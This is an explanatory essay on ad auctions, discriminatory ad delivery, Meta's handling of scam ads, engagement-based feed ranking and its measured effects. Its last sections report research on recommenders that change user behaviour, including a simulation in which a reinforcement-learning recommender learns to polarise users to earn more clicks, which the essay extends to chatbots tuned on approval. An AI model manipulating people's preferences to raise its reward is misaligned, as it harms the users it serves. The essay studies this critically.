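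Adding a control group for each ad gives a valid estimate of what ad A achieved among A's audience and what ad B achieved among B's, but the audiences still differ, so this doesn't solve the problem either. Platforms could show both ads to the same mix of users during a test, but Braun and Schwartz point out that the platform and the advertiser would then get fewer responses while the test ran.

Braun and Schwartz encountered the problem in 2018, when they helped the City of Detroit find out which messages would attract job applicants. They tested 14 ads on Facebook and Instagram users aged 18 to 40 who lived near the city. The ads reached 96,150 people, 50.2% of them women. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the ads for a domestic violence unit, which mostly pictured women, but 47.4% of those who saw the ads for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. The differences are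 small, and the experiment doesn't show that they changed which ad won. Braun and Schwartz use worked examples to show that differences in audience can reverse which ad wins, and they study these reversals further in simulations. They argue that the traits Facebook doesn't report matter more than sex.

In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined those traits using internal Meta data that outside researchers can't inspect. The data included a set of 72 numbers that summarises each user and that Meta uses to rank ads. Three of the five authors are Meta employees who own its stock. Burtch works for the company eight hours a week alongside his university post, and the fifth author, Brett Gordon, is an academic who also has a position at Amazon.

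In 3,204 lift tests, which withhold an ad from a control group, the two groups were as similar as random assignment should make them. Only 0.16% of the differences in users' characteristics were larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. Lift tests therefore remain a sound way to measure an ad's effect on the people it reached. In 181,890 A/B tests, however, 22% of the differences exceeded that threshold.

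Part of that 22% arose because many advertisers deliberately gave the two versions different audiences or budgets. Burtch and colleagues therefore picked out the tests in which both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding rules. In these tests, 14.4% of differences were still over the threshold when advertisers had asked for conversions, compared with 5.1% when they had asked only to reach many people. The rate was lower for reach because that goal depends less on predicting how each person will behave.

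The imbalance disappeared in the strictest group, in which each ad also consisted of a single still image and users saw it about once. But only three of the 181,890 tests met those conditions. The researchers searched two years of data and found another 17, in which about 3% of the differences on the 72 internal numbers were over the threshold and none of those on demographics or activity were. One of the researchers had also run a test with five ads, identical settings and a fixed position in Facebook's news feed, and it showed no imbalance. So the evidence that careful settings can remove the imbalance comes from 21 tests, though several were large.

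Both teams agree that an ordinary A/B test measures an ad together with the audience the software finds for it. Burtch and colleagues consider this useful because an advertiser who keeps the same settings will get that combination. In the example, ad A really would get a 4.6% click rate. Detroit, however, wanted to know which message to print on posters, and Facebook doesn't choose who sees a poster. The strict settings suit that purpose better, but they leave out the search for likely buyers that many advertisers pay for. Even an advertiser who stays on Facebook can't learn from Meta's A/B tests which ad caused more sales, because the tests count only sales credited to an ad.

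### Jobs and homes that some people don't see

It matters little if the auction shows a cosmetics ad mostly to women, but a similar skew matters in ads for jobs and housing, where US law prohibits discrimination. An advertiser can obey the law when choosing an audience, and the auction can still show the ad mainly to one sex or race.

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran ads about science and technology careers and found that Facebook consistently showed them to more men than women. Yet, as Ali and colleagues recount, women outnumbered men on Facebook and clicked the ads more often. Lambrecht and Tucker suggested that women's higher response rates make them more expensive to reach, so an ad with a modest bid loses more of the auctions for women. If so, the software could produce the skew without predicting that science suits men better.

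Ali and colleagues tested this explanation by running the same ad for the same target audience and changing only the daily budget, from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. An employer with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women because it can't afford to show them the ad.

Price doesn't explain why two ads with the same budget reach different people. Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, each with five pictures: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman, and a scene without people. All the ads targeted the same audience with the same budget and bidding, and they ran at the same time, so they faced the same competition from other advertisers. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white. The audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over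 75% Black, and the audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% female.

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so the researchers had to infer it. They took names from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, and assembled an audience in which the white voters came from one set of regions and the Black voters from another. They could then use Facebook's report on where it had shown the ads to estimate the race of the people who saw them. They ran each housing ad twice, swapping the regions that supplied Black and white voters, in case people in one city preferred a certain kind of house. Some of the housing ads still reached an audience that was 72% Black, while others reached one that was 51% Black.

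These experiments held constant everything an advertiser controls except the ad and the page it linked to, but they couldn't rule out that the audiences differed in their qualifications for the jobs. This matters because US law allows employers to target ads by qualification. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021), Imana and colleagues addressed this by advertising similar jobs at two companies, one with a larger share of women employees. The two ads called for the same qualifications and ran at the same time, but Facebook still delivered them differently to men and women. The same kind of test found no such skew on LinkedIn. One audit can't prove that LinkedIn's system is free of it, but the contrast suggests that advertising jobs online doesn't inevitably produce the skew found on Facebook.

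Such audits supported legal action that led Meta to change its delivery of ads for housing, employment and credit, but not education. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examines these changes. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana and colleagues placed ads for real schools and found evidence of racial discrimination in their delivery.

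In these cases, the delivery system may have predicted clicks correctly. If more men than women click on ads for lumber jobs, showing the ad mainly to men will raise the click rate, and the employer may be satisfied. But women who would have applied lose out because they never learn that the job exists. The click data doesn't record this loss, since these women never saw the ad.

### Fraudulent ads: what the system learned

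Scammers bid in the ad auction on the same terms as legitimate businesses. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, published in November 2025, describes internal documents from 2021 to 2025 by Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, a total that includes ads for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products. Counting only ads with clear signs of fraud, Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion a day and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

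Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the company later found that the true share was lower, because the estimate had counted many legitimate ads. He declined to give a new figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam advertising so far in 2025.

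According to the documents, people who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, because Meta's personalisation system tries to match ads to each user's interests. This could happen through the auction formula. Suppose a scammer bids $1 per click and the software predicts a 1% chance that a user will click. The ad is worth 1 cent a showing and loses to a rival worth 2 cents. If the user then clicks on a similar scam and the prediction rises to 3%, the next such ad is worth 3 cents and wins. A click from someone the ad has fooled looks the same in the data as one from a satisfied customer. Reuters doesn't report how many more scam ads these people saw.

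The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints further Reuters reports from December 2025. One covers Taiwan's requirement that platforms verify the identity of all advertisers. In Meta's own tests, verification reduced scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore by as much as 29%. But many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its algorithms showed the same ads more often to users elsewhere. Meta's staff recognised that both the harm and the revenue would move to other countries.

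One would expect this from software that has a budget to spend and a list of countries to spend it in. If it can't show an ad in one country, it spends the budget on the next-best auctions in another. People in other countries could therefore see more scams without anyone at Meta deciding that they should.

Horwitz also placed test ads in November 2025, asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week on their money. Meta's Advantage+ software suggested ten new versions, including one with the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It recommended that he approve them all so it could test them and shift his spending to the most successful. He refused because some of the claims were false, so the test doesn't show which version the software would have spent the most on.

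### What Meta's managers decided to tolerate

Meta's software also estimates how likely each advertiser is to be a fraud. According to the documents, people at the company decided to ban an advertiser only if that estimate is at least 95%. Under this rule, Meta would ban none of 100 advertisers correctly rated 90% likely to be frauds, even though about 90 of them would be frauds.

If the only choices were to ban an advertiser or do nothing, the 95% threshold would be right for a company that considered banning an honest advertiser 19 times as bad as letting a fraud continue, since 5% × 19 equals 95% × 1. From the perspective of fraud victims, that ratio is likely to be far too high.

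Meta's third option was to use "penalty bids", which make a suspected scammer below the threshold pay more to win an auction. Stone said the aim was to make such advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower total revenue. But the scams that make the most money from each victim can best afford the surcharge, so penalty bids probably do least to stop the most damaging ones.

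Other limits protected revenue more directly. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, about $135 million. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Some large advertisers could collect more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts, while a small one could lose its account after eight strikes for financial fraud. Meta considered verifying all advertisers worldwide, expected this to cost about $2 billion plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided to verify them only where the law required it.

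When software flagged an ad from one of Meta's main Chinese agencies, Meta left the ad running until a person checked it, which could take days. This protected honest advertisers from the software's mistakes, but Meta's staff noted that the delay gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

Events in China give the clearest evidence that the amount of fraud depended on managers as well as on the delivery system. In 2024, Meta calculated that 19% of its advertising revenue from China came from scams and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team and dropped other measures, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said that the team had always been temporary and that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide. Scammers may also have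 changed their methods in the meantime, but the earlier drop shows that staff could roughly halve the problem within months.

European regulators have also focused on the company's decisions. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, said that people in the EU had seen millions of scam ads billions of times. In the Commission's preliminary view, Meta did not properly assess the risk, failed to detect fake accounts that post scam ads in bulk, and gave users poor tools for reporting them. The Commission said the risk had stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. It suggested remedies such as verifying advertisers and training human reviewers better, but did not ask Meta to change how its auction responds to clicks.

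Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026), and said it had removed 159 million scam ads in the past year. It can still reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual revenue. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine would be at least $12 billion. In the internal documents described by Reuters, Meta had anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion.

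## What ranking by engagement selected for

Social media companies rank posts much as they choose ads, by predicting how each user will respond. Posts don't come with a bid, so the company decides how much each kind of response is worth. Engagement means measured user activity, such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time.

### How software ranks a feed

When someone opens the app, software collects the posts it could show and predicts how likely that person is to react to each of them in various ways. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, report that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each predicted chance by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts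 with the highest totals first:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose the choice is between a photo of a friend's hike and a stranger's post insulting the political party the user votes for.

| | Friend's photo | Stranger's insult |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a like | 10% | 2% |
| Predicted chance of a reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Score if a reply counts as one like | 0.105 | 0.05 |
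| Score if a reply counts as 27 likes | 0.235 | 0.83 |

If replies and likes count equally, the photo ranks first with about twice the score. The insult ranks first once a reply is worth more than 3.2 likes, and it leads by a wide margin when a reply is worth 27. The user may be replying to call the stranger a liar, but the formula counts that reply the same as a thank-you.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) cites documentation published in 2023 by X, formerly Twitter, in which a predicted reply can weigh up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A weight that large lets a rare reaction dominate. Replies made up only 6.8% of the reactions in the paper's data, but if each reply counted as 27 likes and every other reaction as one like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the points. A company can still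 have a sensible reason for such a weight, since replying takes more effort than liking.

### From clicks to viewing time to conversation

Companies have changed their main measure of engagement, and each measure favoured different content. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, misleading thumbnails, often sexualised ones, became ubiquitous as a result. YouTube then switched to expected viewing time, under which an ignored video counts as zero minutes and one abandoned after a minute counts as one. TikTok combines several signals, and its documentation describes watching a video to the end as a strong one.

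These invented figures show how much the choice of measure matters:

| | Ten-minute video with a shocking thumbnail | Twenty-minute repair guide | Twelve-second joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per 1,000 recommendations | 200 | 50 | 100 |
| Average viewing after a click | 30 seconds | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Expected viewing per recommendation | 6 seconds | 24 seconds | 1 second |
| Viewings to the end per 1,000 recommendations | 2 | 10 | 80 |

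Ranking by clicks favors a video with a shocking thumbnail, ranking by viewing time favors a repair guide, and ranking by how often people watch to the end favors a joke. YouTube's switch from clicks to viewing time dealt with misleading thumbnails, because a video gains little viewing time if people leave at once. But a conspiracy film that held people for eight minutes would score as well as a repair guide that held them for the same time. On TikTok, videos under 15 seconds remained dominant even after the company removed its limit on length, and Narayanan suggests that this may be because its ranking gives weight to finishing a video.

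In 2018, Facebook adopted a measure it called "meaningful social interactions", which Narayanan describes as a weighted average of likes, other reactions, reshares and comments. The measure was named for its goal, but those four counts don't distinguish a conversation between old friends from a quarrel between strangers. A quarrel may even score higher, because people who are arguing keep replying to each other.

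Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents in 2021, said that a company optimising for likes, reshares and comments would "continue prioritizing polarizing, hateful content". Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) quote her in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* as an example of a widespread hypothesis for which there was little causal evidence. Haugen had seen the company's own research, but her warning didn't include an estimate of how large the effect was.

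Critics of engagement ranking claim that it shows people posts they say they don't want, makes those people worse off, and damages society. Each claim needs separate evidence, because someone can dislike a post without being harmed by it, and a feed that everyone enjoyed could still spread lies.

### What users said they wanted

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden found in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021) that posts about the opposing political side attract a lot of engagement on Facebook and Twitter. This correlation can't show what ranking contributes, because people may follow accounts that post such things.

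Milli and colleagues designed their study to separate the two. In February 2023, for each of 806 American Twitter users, they collected the first ten posts in the ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, saying what emotions each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

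The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked posts differed from the newest ones. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 would move the average post from the 50th percentile to the 77th, and a difference of −0.18 would move it to the 43rd.

| Users' judgement | Ranked posts compared with newest posts |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
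| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |

Across all posts, users slightly preferred the ranked ones. The ranking did worse than chronological order only on political posts, where it picked much angrier material than users wanted. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so by that measure it would have looked like a success.

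The ranked posts made readers feel a little happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep people coming back.

Milli and colleagues then re-sorted about twenty posts for each user by what that user had said they wanted. The new top ten contained less anger and less political hostility. But most of the improvement came from dropping posts by the user's political opponents and posts that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for therefore doesn't always give them a fairer picture of politics, though a platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil posts by opponents that users would welcome.

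In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues had 715 American users of X complete a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A language model labelled the values expressed in posts by the accounts these people followed. The researchers then ordered the values by how much more likely each made a post to reach the ranked "For You" feed, and compared that order with the user's own. A score of 1 would mean that the two orders matched, 0 that they were unrelated, and −1 that they were opposites.

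The accounts people chose to follow matched their values moderately well, with an average score of 0.30, but the ranking's selection from those accounts' posts scored −0.15. The mismatch was mostly among Democrats (−0.23), while the score for Republicans was close to zero (−0.04). A second, preregistered study found scores of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

The heavy weight on replies may explain the gap. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41. Their replies were barely related to their values, and among Democrats the relation was slightly negative (−0.07). If Democrats reply to posts they object to, the formula will show them more such posts. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. The data are also thin, with 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies,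 there were only about 65 replies.

Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises the study as showing that users engage more with content they disagree with, but the likes and reposts suggest the opposite. People's values can also differ from what they want to see in a feed. Someone who values caring above everything else may come to X for football results, and a feed that didn't reflect their values could still suit them well. The study by Milli and colleagues is better evidence of what users want, because it asked them directly about each post.

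The evidence that ranking departs from users' stated preferences is therefore fairly strong for political posts on one platform, but much weaker for feeds in general. Users of the same platform narrowly preferred the ranked posts overall, and neither study covers cooking videos or family photographs.

### Whether users are worse off

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested how toxic posts affect people's use of social media. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension, which recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for two weeks. For the next six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group without telling them. It counted a text as toxic if software predicted that more than three in ten people would find it rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. The hidden texts made up 7% of what the group would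 have seen.

People who saw less toxic content used the platforms less. An index of their engagement across all three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations. On Facebook, they spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day (9%) and saw 27% fewer ads. On Twitter, they saw 6% fewer ads. The researchers estimated the lost advertising revenue at roughly $440 across all participants, or about 60 cents each over the six weeks. The group also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one platform filtered toxic posts, it would lose some of its users' time to competitors.

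A system that ranks posts by engagement would therefore tend to favour toxic ones. The drop in use doesn't show that toxic posts harm readers, and could even mean that people missed them. The researchers tested that possibility in a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18%. But there were signs that they would want more money to read hateful posts again than to read similar neutral ones. Posts with swearing but no hatred showed no such difference, and people found them more entertaining than cleaner versions. People open the comments out of curiosity, so a company can't learn much from those clicks about whether they are glad they looked.

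*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) measured harm directly in a later experiment with 664 people, using an extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. Surprisingly, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among those with the filter, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random in a comparison group had no effect on mental health, so the missing posts alone did not explain the increase.

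The filtered group also became lonelier. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities and institutions. The researchers suggest that people learn from quarrels what their own circle is talking about, and that seeing others behave badly helps them think well of themselves. This was one experiment on desktop users, but its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that toxic posts are what makes social media bad for the average reader.

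Other studies do find that social media harms its users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues summarise three on Facebook. Leaving Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and leaving it before the 2020 election improved emotional health by about 0.06. Facebook's arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006 worsened students' mental health by 0.085. These studies compare having Facebook with not having it, so they don't isolate the effect of ranking. When Facebook arrived at the colleges, it didn't yet let users reshare posts, and it introduced its "meaningful social interactions" measure more than a decade later.

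Experiments that changed only the ranking have found no effect on well-being. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) switched 4,965 X users between ranked and chronological feeds. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people for six months.

Questions about mood may miss users' regret over how they spent their time. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, compare a social media company to a party host who keeps refilling the crisps because a guest keeps eating them, though the guest may have been hoping to eat less. They argue that a user who stays up late scrolling and regrets it has been badly served, even though every measure of engagement went up, and that weak competition leaves such users with few alternatives. This is plausible, but they don't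 measure how much regret the ranking causes.

So far, the evidence that engagement ranking makes the average user unhappier is weak. It could still seriously harm a small number of people without changing the average much, and experiments of this size would probably miss that harm.

### Whether society is worse off

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran experiments that changed what consenting users saw. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random sample of users from the ranked feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The study covered about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram from October to December, according to Princeton SPIA (2023).

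The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. But on both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. After three months, there was no significant change in their political knowledge, disagreement on issues or affective polarisation, which is the difference between how warmly people feel about their own party and about the other one.

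Critics have questioned the experiment's control condition because Facebook made emergency changes to its ranked feed after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not take these changes into account. Some people in the control group therefore saw a ranked feed with less misinformation than usual. Facebook had announced the changes publicly, but the study's independent rapporteur, Michael Wagner, said the researchers had not widely discussed them, according to Courthouse News. The criticism applies most directly to the finding about untrustworthy sources, but less misinformation in the control feed would also have made any effect on attitudes harder to detect.

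A chronological feed is also a poor stand-in for a well-designed one. One expert responding in Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* observes that people join groups and follow pages assuming that software will sort the results. Without sorting, the most frequent posters dominate the feed. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether some other ranking would be better for society than Facebook's.

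Gauthier and colleagues found evidence that switching off an algorithm may not undo what it has already done. In the summer of 2023, they paid X users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, and switching them to the ranked feed moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching users from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

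The difference may come from whom people follow. Users who switched to the ranked feed were more likely to start following conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the same accounts. The Meta experiment only took people off the ranked feed, so it could have missed an effect from years earlier. But the X users who had chosen a chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which might also explain why they reacted differently.

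It is less clear that engagement caused the shift, because Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm as a whole, and they note that the effects of such a system can depend on its owner's preferences. Posts in X's ranked feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. They were also somewhat more likely to be conservative and much less likely to come from news organisations (11% against 27%). Switching between the feeds, in either direction, did not change how people felt about the two parties.

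Researchers have changed those feelings by altering the ranking more directly. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. They moved these posts up or down the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days, which changed feelings towards the other party by about two degrees on a 100-degree scale.

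Stray and colleagues tested five rankings that used various methods to promote posts that inform people or help them see the other side's point of view. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the change would reverse about two and a half years of growth. On an index that also covers social distance, the improvement was only 0.027 standard deviations. The rankings had no effect on support for partisan violence or on knowledge of the news.

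People used Facebook slightly less with the new rankings but used X slightly more, by 0.32 minutes a day. Together with the toxicity experiment, this suggests that improving a feed by hiding posts that make people curious reduces use, while promoting better posts sometimes doesn't.

These small effects fit the view that feeds mostly reveal existing divisions. Williams argues for this view at length in *Scapegoating the Algorithm*. American polarisation began to rise decades before social media. Between 1996 and 2016 it grew most among older people, who used social media least. In a study of twelve rich countries, half became less polarised over the past four decades, a period that includes the spread of social media. Williams also stresses that people seek out content they already agree with, as users in the study by Milli and colleagues did when they could choose for themselves.

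Williams' comparison of countries is good evidence that social media is not enough to polarise a country, but it can't rule out that feeds made matters worse in countries that had other reasons to polarise. He is less convincing when he asks why, if algorithms did the damage, misinformation and distrust are worst on the American right, when platforms don't run different algorithms for liberals and conservatives. One possible answer is that the same algorithm can affect groups differently. In the X experiment, a single algorithm promoted conservative posts to everyone, and the effect seemed to be concentrated among Republicans and independents. Williams claims only moderately strong confidence that social media is not the main cause, and allows that it may accelerate bad trends.

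There is only weak evidence that engagement ranking has made Americans much more hostile to each other. There is better evidence that a ranked feed can shift political opinions, but it comes from one platform in one summer. The experiments behind both findings changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone, so they don't measure how ranking changes what people post. In the toxicity experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts wrote posts that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. According to research Narayanan cites, American politicians became less civil online because incivility won them more attention. If so, their rude posts reached people in every group of every experiment, including those with a chronological feed.

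## When a recommender learns from behaviour it has changed

Companies train recommenders on people's responses to earlier recommendations. Anything that changes how people behave, even for a few days, therefore changes what the software learns. An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests how large the effect of a small change can be.

### A bedtime campaign that increased late-night viewing

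In 2022 the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies the platform's promotion of these clips from 29 April to 6 May. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When one of them used the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the software added a fixed bonus to the ranking score of every reminder clip. The bonus made a clip more likely to appear but didn't guarantee it. It ended for that user once one clip had appeared, so each person received at most one boosted clip, on a platform that recommends about 400 videos a day to a typical user.

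The researchers compared 100,000 people from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. and 2.18% more time overall. Their late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week after the campaign and 3.6% higher in the eighth. The increase in total use fell to 1% or less, and after six weeks it was too small to detect.

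These averages cover the whole treatment group, but only 18.5% of its members saw a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. If the reminders caused the entire increase, the people who saw one because of the boost increased their late-night viewing by an amount equal to 93% of the average user's. People who open the app at 3 a.m. already use it more than average at that hour, so their own viewing rose by a smaller percentage. That is still a very large response to one video that usually lasted less than 30 seconds.

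Two checks suggest that the experiment worked as designed. The boost made no difference to people who never opened the app at night that week, or to how long people watched live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking doesn't select. Among people who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group. This is a weak sign that the message worked on some people, though it could be chance.

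### How one clip could change the feed

Luo and colleagues think that the campaign accidentally retrained the recommender. Suppose a user would be happiest if celebrities made up 10% of her feed, but the software's estimate is 2%, so it gives her 2%. She rarely sees such videos, so she produces few responses that could correct the estimate. In the researchers' model, new data move the estimate part of the way to the truth:

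new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

The weight ω lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the new data are more informative. The model assumes that changing the feed is costly, so the platform does it only when the estimate has moved by enough, say two percentage points. If an ordinary week gives ω = 0.1, the estimate rises to 2.8% and the feed doesn't change. Then the boost shows her a celebrity clip and she watches it. If that raises ω to 0.5, the estimate rises to 6% and the software starts showing her three times as many celebrity videos. It continues after the boost ends because the new estimate remains.

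Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration". Bandit algorithms explore like this on purpose.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in the treatment group's feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group's, and the share of anime was 2.5% higher, while the shares of cars and books were 1.8% and 2.4% lower. The categories that gained most tended to be those that had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign. If the clips had only been novel or persuasive, their effect would probably have faded once they stopped, without changing the rest of the feed.

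The clips might instead have advertised celebrities and so made people want to watch more related videos. To test this, the researchers separated what the software recommended from how often people watched what it recommended. If the clips had worked as advertising, the viewing rate should have risen most for videos related to celebrities. It rose in most categories, with no clear link to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the clips made people like the platform more in general, but live viewing didn't change, which counts against that explanation.

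Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, rising from 2.03% of the feed to about 2.04%, which fits the paper's explanation poorly. If the software had discovered a hidden demand for celebrities, the share of celebrity videos should have risen at least as much as that of games. Some of the shift towards games could also come from the extra late-night viewing itself, since the ranking takes the time of day into account. The model also predicts that the feed will change most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates have this pattern, but the differences between groups are not statistically significant.

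The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the campaign increased late-night use for weeks, but weaker evidence that retraining was the reason, because the researchers saw what the platform recommended but not how its model changed. A more direct test would have kept half of the treatment group's responses to the clips out of the training data. The measured effect may also be smaller than the true effect, because the software trains on everyone's responses and could have changed the control group's feeds as well.

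### Why software might gain by changing its users

On this account, the software found a preference that people already had. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the stronger claim that software built to maximise clicks changes people's preferences to make their clicks easier to predict. In his view, people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the software makes people more extreme. He presents this as already happening, with grave consequences for democracy.

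Whether software can gain in this way depends on which clicks count towards its reward. This example simplifies a simulation from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). A left-wing reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article she sees hardens her views and raises her click rate on left-wing articles by three percentage points. The software has 30 articles to recommend.

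| Right-wing articles shown first | Expected clicks on them | Later click rate on left-wing articles | Expected clicks on the remaining articles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 55% | 13.75 | 14.25 |
| 10 | 1 | 70% | 14 | 15 |

Software rewarded only for the next click always shows her a left-wing article, because she has a 40% chance of clicking on it and a 10% chance of clicking on the alternative. Software rewarded for all 30 clicks does best by first showing her ten articles she dislikes, because they change her preferences and lead to more clicks later. The same logic applies to any program trained on people's reactions, including a chatbot tuned on user approval.

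The incentive disappears if people are hard to change. Showing one right-wing article loses 0.3 clicks, so it must raise the click rate on the remaining 29 articles by more than about one percentage point to make up the loss. If the change lasted over 3,000 articles, a hundredth of a point would be enough, but such a small effect would be much harder to detect among the ordinary variation in clicks.

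### What happened to simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans call this behaviour "user tampering". They say a recommender exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend in a world where recommendations did not affect people's later preferences.

The simulation had five types of user, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and three sources of articles. The recommender was trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward from each action. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of its 30 recommendations to learn what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, despite getting few clicks, and in the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With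 centrists, whose preferences it couldn't shift, it recommended what they liked.

Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, citing studies in which people who saw opposing views became more partisan. They therefore tested whether software could discover and use such an effect, not whether the effect is common. Tampering also brought little extra reward, since a crude program that made the first third of its recommendations at random and then stuck to the most successful source did about as well. The researchers still find the result worrying, because the learning program arrived at tampering each time they retrained it.

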